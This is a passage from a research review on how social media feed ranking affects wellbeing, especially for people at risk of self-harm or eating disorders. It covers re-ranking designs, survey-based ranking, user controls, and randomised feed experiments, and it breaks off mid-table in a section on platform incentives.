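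RankAid's two weights could serve as separate controls. Setting β to zero would stop the extra supportive content but continue to demote risky posts, which might suit someone who is tired of advice. Setting α to zero would stop demoting risky posts but keep the supportive content. *Recommending With, Not For* (2025) similarly suggests letting people filter out particular topics or refuse certain types of recommendation. Some people will opt out because they want to see harmful posts, so an opt-out should restore the ordinary feed with the rules that protect everyone, such as a ban on recommending posts that encourage self-harm.

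Deciding when to stop re-ranking is harder. Viewing is a poor guide, because a person whose feed no longer contains self-harm videos will watch fewer of them whether or not they feel better. If the system treats this as recovery, it will bring the videos back, the person may watch them, and the adjustment will start again. If the system boosts videos about depression and also treats watching them as a sign of distress, the adjustment may continue after the person has recovered. A fixed end date avoids both problems, and the platform can extend it if a new search gives reason for concern.

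Fading out the re-ranking gradually, rather than ending it suddenly, brings back some of the wrong items first. In the worked case with weights of 0.3, if vulnerability starts at 1 and halves every day, item A returns to the top after about 12 hours. The risky items with the largest leads in relevance return first, and these are the ones the person finds hardest to resist. It would be better to fade out the boost but keep the full penalty until the end date.

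### Losing touch with peers

Ramírez-Cifuentes and colleagues labelled accounts as harmful if they belonged to people with anorexia in the contemplation stage or the one before it. Their system therefore steers people away from others in the same position. This may protect them from competition over weight loss, but it may also separate them from the only people they feel understand them.

The best evidence on this conflict is a 2022 survey of 5,294 people, reported in *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* (Marchant, Lewis and colleagues, 2026). Most respondents were 16 or 17, and about 95% had a history of self-harm. Of those with a history, 77% said seeing self-harm content online had led them to hurt themselves more severely. Only 1.5% of all respondents said seeing or sharing it improved their mood. These answers are a strong reason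 to demote such posts, although people can't know for certain what they would have done without seeing them.

Yet 79% thought platforms' restrictions could make someone feel bad or isolated, and respondents split almost evenly on whether the restrictions made social media safer. About 90% of respondents who had posts removed for mental health or self-harm content said the removal had harmed them. Some had only shown healed scars. The survey's sample was not representative, and its questions covered restrictions in general, not re-ranking. Demotion might hurt less than removal because the author receives no notice, but an author who suddenly gets no replies may conclude that nobody cares.

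For 53%, the effect of self-harm content depended on how they felt at the time, which supports adjusting the feed temporarily rather than permanently. Most (88%) wanted more control over what they saw.

A platform could reduce the risk of isolation by re-ranking only recommended posts from strangers and leaving posts from accounts the person follows in place. It would need exceptions for posts that describe methods of self-harm or encourage it. This would work badly for someone whose friends urge one another to eat less, since their posts may do harm without breaking any rule. Such a person may need other company before they can give up those friends, so the platform could suggest a moderated peer group and let them choose when to mute their friends' accounts.

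## Ranking everyone's feed by what people say they value

Re-ranking feeds for people in distress helps only those the platform recognises, and many leave no sign that it could detect. A better formula for everyone's feed would reach them too. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide by researchers and industry veterans, recommends ranking for "long-term user value", meaning what people want when they think ahead rather than what they do on impulse. The guide leaves each platform to decide how to measure this.

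### Asking people and predicting their answers

The simplest method is to ask users what they value. A platform puts a question such as "Was this worth your time?" under a small random sample of posts, then trains a model to predict how each person would answer for every other post. The prediction becomes another term in the ranking score. Facebook said in April 2021 that it would use such direct feedback more, as Benton (2021) reported in *Facebook is going to ask you more often what you want*. By 2024, five of the seven platforms that Cunningham and colleagues consulted were using surveys about individual items.

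The invented video feed scored videos on likes, comments and complete views, and ranked a distressing clip (1.85) above a video of practical advice (1.32). Suppose the platform also adds to each score three times the predicted probability that the viewer will say the video was worth their time. If that probability is 0.20 for the clip and 0.60 for the advice, the advice now ranks higher, with 3.12 to the clip's 2.45.

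| Item | Engagement score | Worth my time | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressing clip | 1.85 | 3 × 0.20 = 0.60 | 2.45 |
| Practical advice | 1.32 | 3 × 0.60 = 1.80 | 3.12 |

The advice now ranks first, as it would with any survey weight above about 1.33. The platform did not need to label the clip harmful or guess who is in distress.

But the order changes only because the model's predictions for the two videos are far apart. One platform reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation. A model that weak tends to predict something close to the average for every video. If it predicted 0.35 for the clip and 0.45 for the advice, the scores would be 2.90 and 2.67, and the clip would rank first again. The platform could put the advice first by raising the survey weight above 5.3, but that would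 also increase the effect of the model's errors.

Predicting what people value more accurately requires more survey answers, but few people respond. Random sampling keeps the heaviest users from dominating the data, as they do with likes and comments. But people can still skip the question, and those who are scrolling unhappily late at night may be especially likely to do so. Platform staff also told Cunningham and colleagues that the same model could perform differently on posts about cats and posts about politics, so a company should check its accuracy on mental health content separately.

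The wording of survey questions matters too. "Worth your time" is a low bar, and people rarely choose anything below 4 on five-point scales. YouTube has tried to spread out the answers with options that run from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

Answers can also be aspirational, as when viewers say an advice video was worth their time because they feel it should have been. The platform partly wants to know these aspirations, since they are a large part of what engagement ranking leaves out. But nobody benefits from a feed of worthy videos they never watch, which is a good reason to keep some engagement in the formula.

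A sincere answer may still be a poor guide to wellbeing, as with the teenager who found self-harm posts validating at 13. Asking people again a day or a month later would catch some changes of mind, though they may not remember which posts they saw.

Creators will adapt to a survey term as they have adapted to likes. If the maker of the distressing clip adds "this could save someone's life" and the predicted probability rises from 0.20 to 0.45, the clip's score becomes 3.20 and it ranks above the advice. Cunningham and colleagues note that platforms can game surveys too, by trying different wordings until the answers to an innocuous question justify a demotion they already wanted to make.

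### Quality scores and retention

A quality score rates the item and is the same for every viewer. Paid raters, or a model trained on their labels, can assign it. It works for people who never answer surveys. Ranking by quality may not reduce use of a platform much. When YouTube demoted "trashy" or tabloid-style videos, watch time fell by 0.5% in three weeks but had more than recovered after three months.

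A quality score, like RankAid's single risk score, ignores differences between viewers, who also disagree about what quality means. Some platforms address this by looking for posts that very different groups of users engage with, which tends to pick out better material in politics. This method suits mental health less well, because a story about recovering from psychosis may mean a great deal to a few people and nothing to the rest.

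Retention, or whether people keep coming back over months, is easy to measure for every user and may reflect disappointment that doesn't show up in clicks. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, a person's return is a sign that the app is worthwhile for them. Moehring and colleagues likewise list long-term retention among the clearer signals.

That seems to overrate retention, since people also open apps out of habit or because their friends are there. For someone in distress, retention may even be misleading. A person who gets better, sleeps more and sees friends again may use the app less, and a platform that ranks for retention would count that as a failure. Retention is also hard to optimise. Cunningham and colleagues explain that finding the best weights by experiment takes many large, long tests, while estimates from ordinary usage data are distorted by hidden differences between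 users.

### Controls, limits and breaks

User controls let people state a preference without waiting for a survey. Most platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that only a few per cent of users use any control other than following accounts, though one platform had raised participation as much as tenfold. Defaults have a much larger effect. According to an internal Meta document they cite, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

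Plain language might make controls easier to use. In October 2026 Meta announced that Facebook users could add or remove interests by writing to a chatbot (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). Trattner notes that recommendations can change within the same session, but that Meta combines these instructions with its existing signals. Months of watching weight-loss videos could therefore outweigh a user's request to stop seeing them.

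Trattner wants platforms to distinguish between showing less of a topic, pausing it and excluding it, and to honour a pause for its full length even if the person reads one related article. This matters a great deal to someone recovering from an eating disorder. They may ask on Monday to stop seeing related videos and then linger over one on Thursday, but the request is better evidence of what they want.

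Two of Meta's other apps have similar features:

- Instagram's "Your Algorithm" has a panel where people can add or remove interests and see sample videos for each, according to RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users*.
- Threads accepts requests that begin "Dear Algo". They last three days, and Meta has not disclosed how it weighs them against other signals, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*.

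Threads users can ask to see fewer posts about a topic, but each request lasts only three days. That is long enough to avoid football scores but too short for someone recovering from an illness. The requests are also public posts, so anyone who asks for fewer posts about self-harm tells their followers something very private.

Limits and breaks change how much people see rather than the order they see it in. Meta's *User Control*, a guide to its settings, lists tools for managing time alongside tools for managing content. People normally have to set up the time tools themselves. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2023) presents a system that decides when to suggest a break to each person. In its model, good recommendations bring people back more often, but heavy use drains their interest, which needs rest to recover.

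The effect of a break depends on β, how strongly recommendations draw a person back, and α, how quickly their use would otherwise fade. The model's equations imply that breaks increase the long-run rate of visits only if β is more than twice α. If β is four times α, the best policy is to answer half of the person's requests for content with a suggested break. The person then makes a third more requests but sees a third fewer items.

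Someone might well be better off seeing less, but Saig and Rosenfeld chose the policy to maximise how often people return. They tested it on partly simulated data. The policy doesn't consider the time or how people feel, so it would not suggest a break to someone below the threshold even if it was late at night or they felt bad.

### Inferring value from several behaviours

Because survey answers are scarce, Milli, Belli and Hardt tried to infer value from behaviour that platforms already record in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2021). They assumed that a person either values an item or doesn't, but that the platform can record only the person's behaviour. Their method starts with an anchor, a behaviour whose meaning is nearly certain, and uses it to work out what other behaviours mean. On Twitter, they chose the "See less often" button as the anchor and assumed that nobody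 presses it on something they value.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that people press the button on 2% of the notifications they don't value and never on the ones they do. If they press it on 0.5% of the notifications they reply to, then they don't value a quarter of those notifications (0.5/2), so a reply means there is a 75% chance that they value the notification.

This simple version fails when one behaviour leads to another. People often click on a notification to see what it is before rejecting it, so they might press the button on 3% of clicked notifications. The same calculation would then give an impossible result, that 150% of them were unwanted. Using a separate rejection rate for clicked notifications fixes this. If people reject 8% of the unwanted notifications they click on, then 3/8 of all clicked notifications were unwanted, and the probability that a clicked notification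 was valued is about 63%.

The researchers had the same problem with three days of real data from millions of users. When they assumed the behaviours were related only through value, most of the estimated probabilities came out negative. The results made more sense once they allowed for people clicking or opening something before rejecting it.

| Behaviour | Probability that the person valued the notification |
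|---|---|
| Switching off notifications | 0% |
| Clicking | 65% |
| Watching a video | 77% |
| Replying | 93% |
| Lingering for more than 12 seconds | 95% |

The method also picks up combinations that an ordinary weighted sum would miss. If someone spent a long time in the app, the probability that they valued the notification was 91% if they had opened it from their phone's home screen, but only 64% if they had clicked on it while already in the app.

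The exact percentages depend on strong assumptions, such as that people valued none of the notifications Twitter sent at random and half of those its algorithm chose. The researchers also warn that if the algorithm had already optimised for clicks, people may have clicked more for reasons other than value. The order of the behaviours is probably more reliable than the percentages.

The method ranks lingering as stronger evidence of value than replying, which is worrying for people in distress. If someone feels compelled to watch eating disorder videos they dislike but never presses "See less often", the method would tend to count their lingering as value. Milli and colleagues suggest comparing the inferred value with people's survey answers, but they had not yet done so. That check should be done before the method is used to rank content about self-harm or eating disorders.

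### More utility for little lost engagement

Any of these changes may reduce engagement, but *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) presents a model in which the reduction is tiny. A platform shows each person two items per visit, and the person picks one or neither. Popular items have a utility, or benefit, of 1 for everyone. Niche items have a utility of (1 − p)/p for a small share of people, p, and −1 for everyone else. If p is 1%, one person in a hundred gets 99 and the rest get −1, so the average utility of niche items is zero. Each item's appeal also varies randomly, so people don't always choose the same type.

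If p is small enough, the platform gets the most engagement by showing two popular items every time. Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that starts with one popular item and one niche item, then switches to popular items once a person's choices suggest they are not a niche fan. The discount factor sets how much weight the platform gives to future visits.

| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in utility |
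|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the first visit counts) | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |

The loss is small because the test is short. Someone who dislikes niche items chooses something 84% of the time when shown two popular items, and 76% of the time when shown one popular and one niche item. But fans in this model almost always pick the niche item straight away, so the platform can stop testing anyone who doesn't, usually after one visit. With a discount factor of 0.99, roughly 100 visits count, so one slightly worse visit makes little difference.

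The gain is large because a few people gain a lot. With p at 1%, each fan gains about 97 units per visit, which raises the average across all users by nearly 1, from 1.86. The other 99% gain nothing and lose a little on the first visit. Engagement barely changes, because a choice counts once whether the person likes the item slightly or loves it.

The pattern persisted in simulations where tastes were less extreme and the platform didn't know them in advance, as long as a small minority valued niche items very highly. Platforms have some reason to think such minorities exist, because people can find it very comforting to watch a video about their own very specific experience.

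The model's most important assumption is that people always choose what is best for them, which rules out compulsive use. If someone with an eating disorder picked an extreme diet video from every pair, the policy would treat them as a fan and keep offering more. The model is a good argument for occasionally showing people unfamiliar but safe items, but it can't show that protecting them from their impulses would require equally little sacrifice.

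### MySky's adjustable feed

Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta's MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky, lets people change the ranking formula themselves. It had more than 60,000 daily users by September 2026, according to *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026). A settings panel shows the ranking stages in order. People first choose how much of the feed should come from accounts they follow, posts those accounts liked, authors and topics they have liked before, and popular posts. They then set weights for how engaging and how constructive a post is. Finally, MySky penalizes repeated authors and topics.

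A published screenshot shows both ranking weights at 0.50. If MySky simply adds the weighted scores, a post that scores 0.9 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness gets 0.55, and ranks below one that scores 0.5 and 0.7, which gets 0.60. If someone changed the weights to 0.7 for engagement and 0.3 for constructiveness, the first post would rank higher, with 0.69 to the second's 0.56.

*Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) explains what counts as constructive. Posts score higher for signs of reasoning, personal experience, curiosity, compassion and respect, and lower for generalisation, scapegoating, moral outrage and toxicity. Posts that express anger or disagreement can still score well. People can also ask why a particular post appeared.

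This measures how people treat one another, and it could go wrong with content about mental illness. A gentle first-person account of eating almost nothing might score highly for personal experience and compassion. A furious post from someone who has just hurt themselves might get a low score, though that person may badly need a reply. MySky's growth shows that some people want this kind of control, but people who seek out a new feed and adjust its settings are unlikely to be typical.

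### Which of these aim at wellbeing

None of these systems ranks by wellbeing itself. "Worth your time" surveys are meant to improve satisfaction with single items, and MySky's constructiveness score is meant to promote civility. Optimizing for retention and adding breaks, as Saig and Rosenfeld do, are both meant to keep people using the platform. People can use controls for any purpose, whether to improve their wellbeing or to get more videos that make them feel worse.

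Wellbeing would be hard to put directly into the formula. A person might see 2,000 posts in a week and then answer one question about how they have been feeling, and the answer can't show which posts were responsible. Cunningham and colleagues describe questions about a whole session as a useful halfway point. These would at least detect when an evening of watching videos was worse than the individual videos would suggest.

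A company can still use measures of wellbeing to choose the weights. It could randomly assign people to feeds with a "worth my time" weight of 0, 3 or 6, and measure their mood, life satisfaction and symptoms for a year, the minimum length that Moehring and colleagues recommend for testing changes to ranking. If people whose feeds had a weight of 3 found them more worthwhile but felt no better than people whose feeds had a weight of 0, the company would know that it had improved only their satisfaction with the feed.

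## Experiments on changed feeds and users' wellbeing

To find out whether a new ranking formula makes people better off, researchers have to change the feed for some people at random and then ask everyone how they are. Platforms already randomize feeds in ordinary product tests, often called A/B tests, in which they give some users a new ranking and compare their clicks, likes and viewing time with other users' over days or weeks. These tests fairly measure what people do but not how they feel, since someone may close the app early because they are relaxed enough to sleep or because a video upset them.

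### What a fair test needs

Researchers should choose a wellbeing measure and register it publicly before the trial starts. A trial that compares ten unrelated outcomes has a 40% chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference even if the new feed changes nothing, and researchers may be tempted to focus their paper on that difference.

They also need many participants, because any average effect is likely to be small. Studies of people who leave a platform altogether give a rough idea of the size to expect. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) reports two large randomised experiments from the weeks before the 2020 US election. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only the first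 of those weeks. For Instagram, the difference was 0.041. The table gives the number of people a simple trial needs for an 80% chance of detecting effects of different sizes.

| True effect, in standard deviations | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 390 |
| 0.06 | 4,400 |
| 0.03 | 17,400 |

A trial needs fewer participants if they are asked about their wellbeing before it as well as after. If the first answers explain half of the variation in the later ones, the trial needs half as many people.

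The trial should also last for months. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* (Metzler and Garcia, 2023) reviews studies in which people's life satisfaction was unchanged after a week without Facebook but higher after four weeks.

Researchers should analyze vulnerable users' results separately and include enough of these users in the trial to make that analysis informative. They should identify vulnerable users from answers given before the feed changes rather than from searches for self-harm during the trial, which the new feed may have affected.

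Dropout can make a new feed appear to improve wellbeing when it hasn't. Suppose two groups average 60 on a 100-point wellbeing scale, and the unhappiest tenth of each group averages 30. If one group gets the new feed and its unhappiest tenth leaves as a result, the average among those who remain rises to 63, although nobody feels any better. Researchers therefore have to check who left as well as how many. They also have to ask about other apps, because some users in Kalra's Indian study reported spending more time on them after their feed changed.

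Platforms could easily run such trials, but outside researchers mostly rely on browser extensions, which rearrange a feed as it loads on a computer and don't affect phone apps. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer option, in which independent researchers can build their own recommender on an open network such as Bluesky and let real users scroll through it.

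### The experiments since 2023

Metzler and Garcia wrote in 2023 that they knew of no research on how changing the metrics an algorithm optimises could support individual wellbeing. They knew of only one study that had isolated an algorithm's effect on mood. It found that when Facebook showed people fewer positive posts, they became 0.1% less likely to post something positive.

Researchers have since run several large experiments on feeds, nearly all of them to reduce political hostility. In some, the researchers also asked participants how they felt.

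The largest is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, led by Jonathan Stray, who later co-created the adjustable feed MySky. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, report its results. Between September 2024 and February 2025, a browser extension changed what 9,386 Americans saw on Facebook, X and Reddit. The team randomly assigned each person to their ordinary feed or to one of five others:

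- The first moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- The second did the same and also moved down insults, threats and moral outrage.
- The third replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- The fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected supporters of both parties to value.
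- The fifth added news from 95 credible sources, until news made up as much as 15% of the feed.

The ordinary feeds went through the same server with the same delay, so slow loading could not explain any difference between the groups.

In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested a narrower change (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). They used a language model to find political posts that expressed at least four of eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. These posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw on X. For a week, a browser extension moved them far down the feed for some people and added more for others. The two parts of the study included 727 and 529 people, and each had its own control group.

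Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,000 American Bluesky users over the eight weeks around the 2024 election. The researchers randomly assigned each user one of three feeds. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, one showed the newest posts first, and the third, a "diversified" feed, demoted toxic posts and people who post constantly.

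Two other teams, both focused on politics, compared ranked feeds with chronological ones. Meta let a team of academics do this on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, and Gauthier and colleagues did it on X for seven weeks.

### Mood

Moving hostile posts down the feed made people less angry and less sad while scrolling. Piccardi and colleagues occasionally placed a short survey in the feed, asking people to rate how strongly they felt an emotion, from 0 ("none at all") to 100 ("extremely"). The table gives the average differences from the control groups, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

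| Emotion | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | −5.1 (−7.7 to −2.4) | +5.1 (2.1 to 8.2) |
| Sadness | −3.7 (−6.4 to −0.9) | +4.4 (1.0 to 7.8) |

Participants' feelings of calm and excitement did not change. Adding and removing hostile posts had opposite effects, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. About three-quarters of participants also said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few could have guessed what the researchers hoped to find.

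But these figures probably overstate the effect on a whole evening of scrolling. In the first experiment, the survey appeared just after a hostile post in the control group's feed, and at the point where the software had removed one in the other group's feed, so the comparison was between people who had just seen a hostile post and people who had not. Only about one post in ten was hostile, so the two groups' answers at random moments would probably have differed less.

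The day after the experiment ended, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they recalled feeling each emotion on social media over the past week. Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the effects were probably short-lived. They may be right, but with about 360 people in each group, the demotion experiment could easily have missed a lasting effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

The audit of Twitter by Milli and colleagues also measured reactions to individual posts, and found that engagement-ranked tweets made readers angrier than recent ones did. Neither study shows that a calmer feed leaves people in a better mood for the rest of the day.

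The Prosocial Ranking Challenge used a question in people's feeds to ask whether reading the platform that day had made them feel "angry, sad, or disgusted". The estimated effect of the changed feeds was −0.016, but so few people answered that the standard error was 0.282, and the question could have detected only a large change.

After the election, Bluesky users with the diversified feed enjoyed the platform more than those with the engagement-ranked feed. Northwestern University gives no figure for the difference, and enjoying an app is closer to satisfaction with a product than to mood. But the result is evidence against the idea that people find a less toxic feed dull.

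### Wellbeing

Only the Prosocial Ranking Challenge used an established wellbeing scale, the WHO-5. People report how often in the past two weeks they felt cheerful, calm and active, woke up rested, and had a daily life full of things that interested them. The trial's public registration, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), lists mental health first among its primary outcomes, so the team did not choose that outcome after seeing the data.

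| Outcome | Average effect of the five feeds, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing (WHO-5) | −0.003 | −0.040 to 0.034 |
| Quality of experiences on the platforms | −0.038 | −0.062 to −0.014 |
| Hostility towards the other party | −0.027 | −0.051 to −0.003 |

The average effect on wellbeing was almost exactly zero. Estimates for the five feeds ranged from −0.016 to 0.013, and none was statistically significant. The upper end of the interval for the average was 0.034, below the gain from leaving either Facebook or Instagram. The trials used different questionnaires and different people, but this is still good evidence that these five feeds, used in this way, did not improve the average person's wellbeing as much as leaving either platform did.

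People's experiences on the platforms became slightly worse, according to a measure that combined questions about whether they had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen something that affected them badly or seemed bad for the world. Most of the decline came from the feeds that added news or challenged stereotypes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's blog post *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests two reasons: the team had not tested the feeds on users first, and more news about the other party may simply be depressing. The feeds that only reordered posts had no clear effect on people's experiences.

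Many people left the trial. About 17,000 installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and answered a survey, and 3,739 answered the last survey in January. Among those who kept it for a week, 53% answered at least one of the two follow-up surveys. This share was almost the same with and without a changed feed, which is reassuring, but unhappy people could still have left one group while happy people left the other. Stray and colleagues looked for such differences by sex, race, education, income, party, social media use and political hostility, but not by wellbeing at the start. They could, because everyone completed the WHO-5 before the feeds changed.

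### Polarisation

These changes affected political hostility more clearly than wellbeing. Researchers usually measure this hostility by asking people how warmly they feel towards each party, on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees. In the week-long trial on X, people who saw fewer hostile posts warmed to the other party by 2.1 degrees (95% CI 0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more cooled by 2.5 degrees (0.2 to 4.8). The Prosocial Ranking Challenge narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by about 1.5 degrees, though this result is not statistically significant by itself.

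The Challenge's broader index of hostility, in the table above, did show a statistically significant fall. But the trial had ten primary outcomes, and after a strict correction for that many comparisons, the decline in people's experiences would still be significant while the fall in hostility would not. The evidence that the five feeds made people less hostile is therefore weaker than the evidence that they made social media slightly less pleasant.

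Stray and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that chronological feeds didn't reduce polarisation on Facebook, Instagram or X. Such feeds can still contain plenty of hostile posts. On Bluesky, though, ranking by engagement increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with a chronological feed. It also made people think the parties were more hostile to each other.

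These results are not evidence about wellbeing, since a person may come to think better of the other party and still sleep badly. One feed in the Challenge, which added news, reduced hostility the most but also worsened people's experiences the most.

### Time spent

| Change to the feed | Length of trial | Change in use |
|---|---|---|
| More constructive posts (two of the Challenge's feeds) | Several months | Facebook −7%, Reddit −11%, X +11% |
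| Hostile posts moved down on X | One week | None clear, or slightly less |
| Chronological feed on Instagram | Three months | −10% |
| Chronological feed on Facebook | Three months | −20% |
| Random posts on an Indian video platform | | −35% |

In general, changes that kept most of the existing ranking reduced use much less than changes that replaced the ranking. People use a platform much less if it stops predicting what they want, but not necessarily if it adds another aim to those predictions.

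The Challenge's percentages represent very small changes in daily use. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. Across the three platforms, use fell by 0.19 minutes a day, or about 2%, and the interval just includes zero (−0.40 to 0.03).

Stray and colleagues present these figures as averages for all five feeds, but they are almost identical to the paper's figures for the two feeds that moved constructive posts up. For X, the estimates for the five feeds average only about 0.13 minutes, and the feed of posts for both parties reduced use of X by half a minute a day. The reported averages probably match those two feeds because the other three started about a month later. The statistical model compares people on the same date who are the same number of days into the trial, so it had almost nobody in the control group to compare with the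 late starters. The claim that prosocial ranking increased time on X therefore probably applies to the two earlier feeds, not to the average of all five.

Some of the extra time on X may have come from Facebook, because Facebook use hardly fell (0.02 minutes a day) among people who had not used X in the two weeks before the feeds changed. The extension could detect people switching between the three platforms, but not switching to TikTok or to a phone.

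Accounts of the trial of hostile posts differ on whether it changed engagement. The 2024 version of the paper reports no significant change in sessions, time spent, or rates of liking and sharing. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which describes the later *Science* version, reports that people whose feeds had fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. ScienceBlog adds that they reacted to a slightly larger share of the posts they saw. A small drop in use is plausible, and the researchers had told participants to use X every day, which may have kept some from leaving.

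In a field experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts. Stray and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that toxic content increases engagement. Facebook once tried ranking posts by whether users considered them "good for the world". According to Metzler and Garcia, people saw less low-quality content but opened Facebook less often.

On Bluesky, people with the engagement-ranked feed did not post, like or share significantly more than others. However, Digital Content Next's *Algorithms alter political information flow on X feeds* (2026) reports that people on X who moved from a chronological feed to the ranked one were more likely to keep up or increase their use. Bluesky's result may partly reflect its users, who lean left and had chosen a network with an unusual amount of control over feeds. A research team's engagement model is also probably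 worse at holding attention than one a large company has refined for years.

### Why the effects on wellbeing are so small

The most obvious explanation is that the trials changed too little of what people saw. Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge used the three platforms on their computers for an average of about 8.5 minutes a day, but about half said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media overall. For those people, the extension altered less than a tenth of their use. If effects grew in proportion to exposure, and changing a tenth of someone's use had an effect of at most 0.034 standard deviations, changing all of it could have an effect of up to about 0.3. An effect that large is unlikely, because it would be more than five times the effect of leaving Facebook, but the Challenge doesn't rule it out.

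Weak treatment is an even bigger problem in trials that rely on willpower. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments in which researchers told young adults to limit their use to 30 or 60 minutes a day. More than 870 people took part. Their mental health did not improve, but most of them exceeded their limits, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of sticking to them. Changing a feed avoids this problem because the software applies the change automatically.

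The feeds were also weak treatments for distress because they weren't designed for it. Four of the Challenge's five feeds aimed to reduce political hostility, and the fifth aimed to improve people's knowledge of the news. None demoted videos about eating disorders or offered coping exercises. The trials of help prompts and of NEON's recovery stories tested material meant for people in difficulty, but they added it to a service without changing how a feed ranks everything else. The Challenge's result is therefore strong evidence that more civil political content doesn't noticeably improve wellbeing, but very weak evidence against the designs for distressed users.

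The short trial is a good explanation for why the week-long study of X found no long-term effects on mood. It is a less convincing explanation for the Challenge, whose last survey came three to four months after the feeds changed. Stray and colleagues cite industry experience that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm. Some effects could still take longer. For example, someone who stops comparing themselves with strangers might need a year to become more confident and make new friends. Metzler and Garcia suggest that constant opportunities to express emotions online could slowly affect how people regulate them, an effect that a trial of a few months would miss.

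A small average effect can also hide a large benefit to a few people. Suppose one participant in ten is vulnerable, and a new feed improves their wellbeing by 0.3 standard deviations but affects nobody else. The average effect is 0.03, which is within the Challenge's interval. A trial of the general public would need about 17,400 people in each group to detect that average, while a trial of vulnerable people alone would need about 175 in each group to detect the effect of 0.3. A feed that helped one small group and harmed another could likewise appear to have no effect.

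Some evidence suggests that effects differ between people. In the trials of leaving platforms, Allcott and colleagues found that people over 35 seemed to account for the benefit of leaving Facebook, and women under 25 for the benefit of leaving Instagram. They describe this analysis as exploratory, so it needs testing in further trials. In the Challenge, the effect on wellbeing did not differ significantly by party, race or sex. The Challenge has not reported separate results for people who began with low wellbeing, who matter most here.

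Changing the feeds of a few thousand people can't show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's. Ranking affects what people post as well as what they see. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) makes this argument about false information. If outrage stopped attracting an audience, some creators would presumably produce less of it. The creators in these trials had no reason to change, because nearly all of their audience still had the ordinary feed. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team expects that polarisation would fall further if a whole platform adopted its feeds. The effects on wellbeing could also be larger, unless creators learned to game the new formula.

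Government action could provide a test on this scale. *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Australia's government has moved to make chronological feeds the default. If platforms introduced the change in randomly chosen regions first, researchers could compare people's wellbeing between regions. If everyone's feed changed on the same day, researchers would find it very hard to separate the effect of the change from that of the season or the news.

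The last explanation is that feeds affect wellbeing less than many critics think. This is probably a large part of the answer for the average person. Even leaving Facebook for six weeks made only a small difference, and health, money and relationships affect people's wellbeing whatever appears on their phones. Metzler and Garcia also point to a natural experiment from 2004 to 2006, when Facebook was spreading across American colleges and did not yet use recommendation algorithms. Its arrival still increased depression, apparently because students compared themselves with one another. Better ranking may do little to reduce such harms.

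A better feed could improve people's wellbeing more than leaving the platform does, because people who leave also lose what was good for them. Suppose harmful posts on a platform reduce someone's wellbeing by 0.16 standard deviations and messages from friends raise it by 0.10. Leaving the platform would improve their wellbeing by 0.06, while a feed that removed only the harmful posts would improve it by 0.16.

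Nobody yet knows which explanation is right for people in distress, but a fairly small trial could help settle it. To detect an improvement of 0.3 standard deviations, researchers would need about 350 consenting people with low wellbeing in each group, assuming half stop answering. A platform could recruit both groups in a day. The researchers could demote harmful posts and add supportive ones for one group, on phones as well as computers, and leave the other group's feeds unchanged. After three months, they could ask both groups about mood, symptoms and use of other apps.

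## What leads platforms to adopt these designs

Most large platforms sell advertising, so they earn less when people scroll less. Hutchinson notes that Meta and other companies have repeatedly said that users claim to prefer a feed without an algorithm but use the app less when they get one. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*. If income fell in proportion to use, a 1% drop in use would cost the company about $2 billion a year.

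A design that helps people may also keep them as customers longer, but the extra income can take years to arrive. For example, a gentler feed might cut monthly income per user by 5% but reduce the share of users who leave each month from 2% to 1.8%.

| | Ordinary feed | Gentler feed |
|---|---|---|
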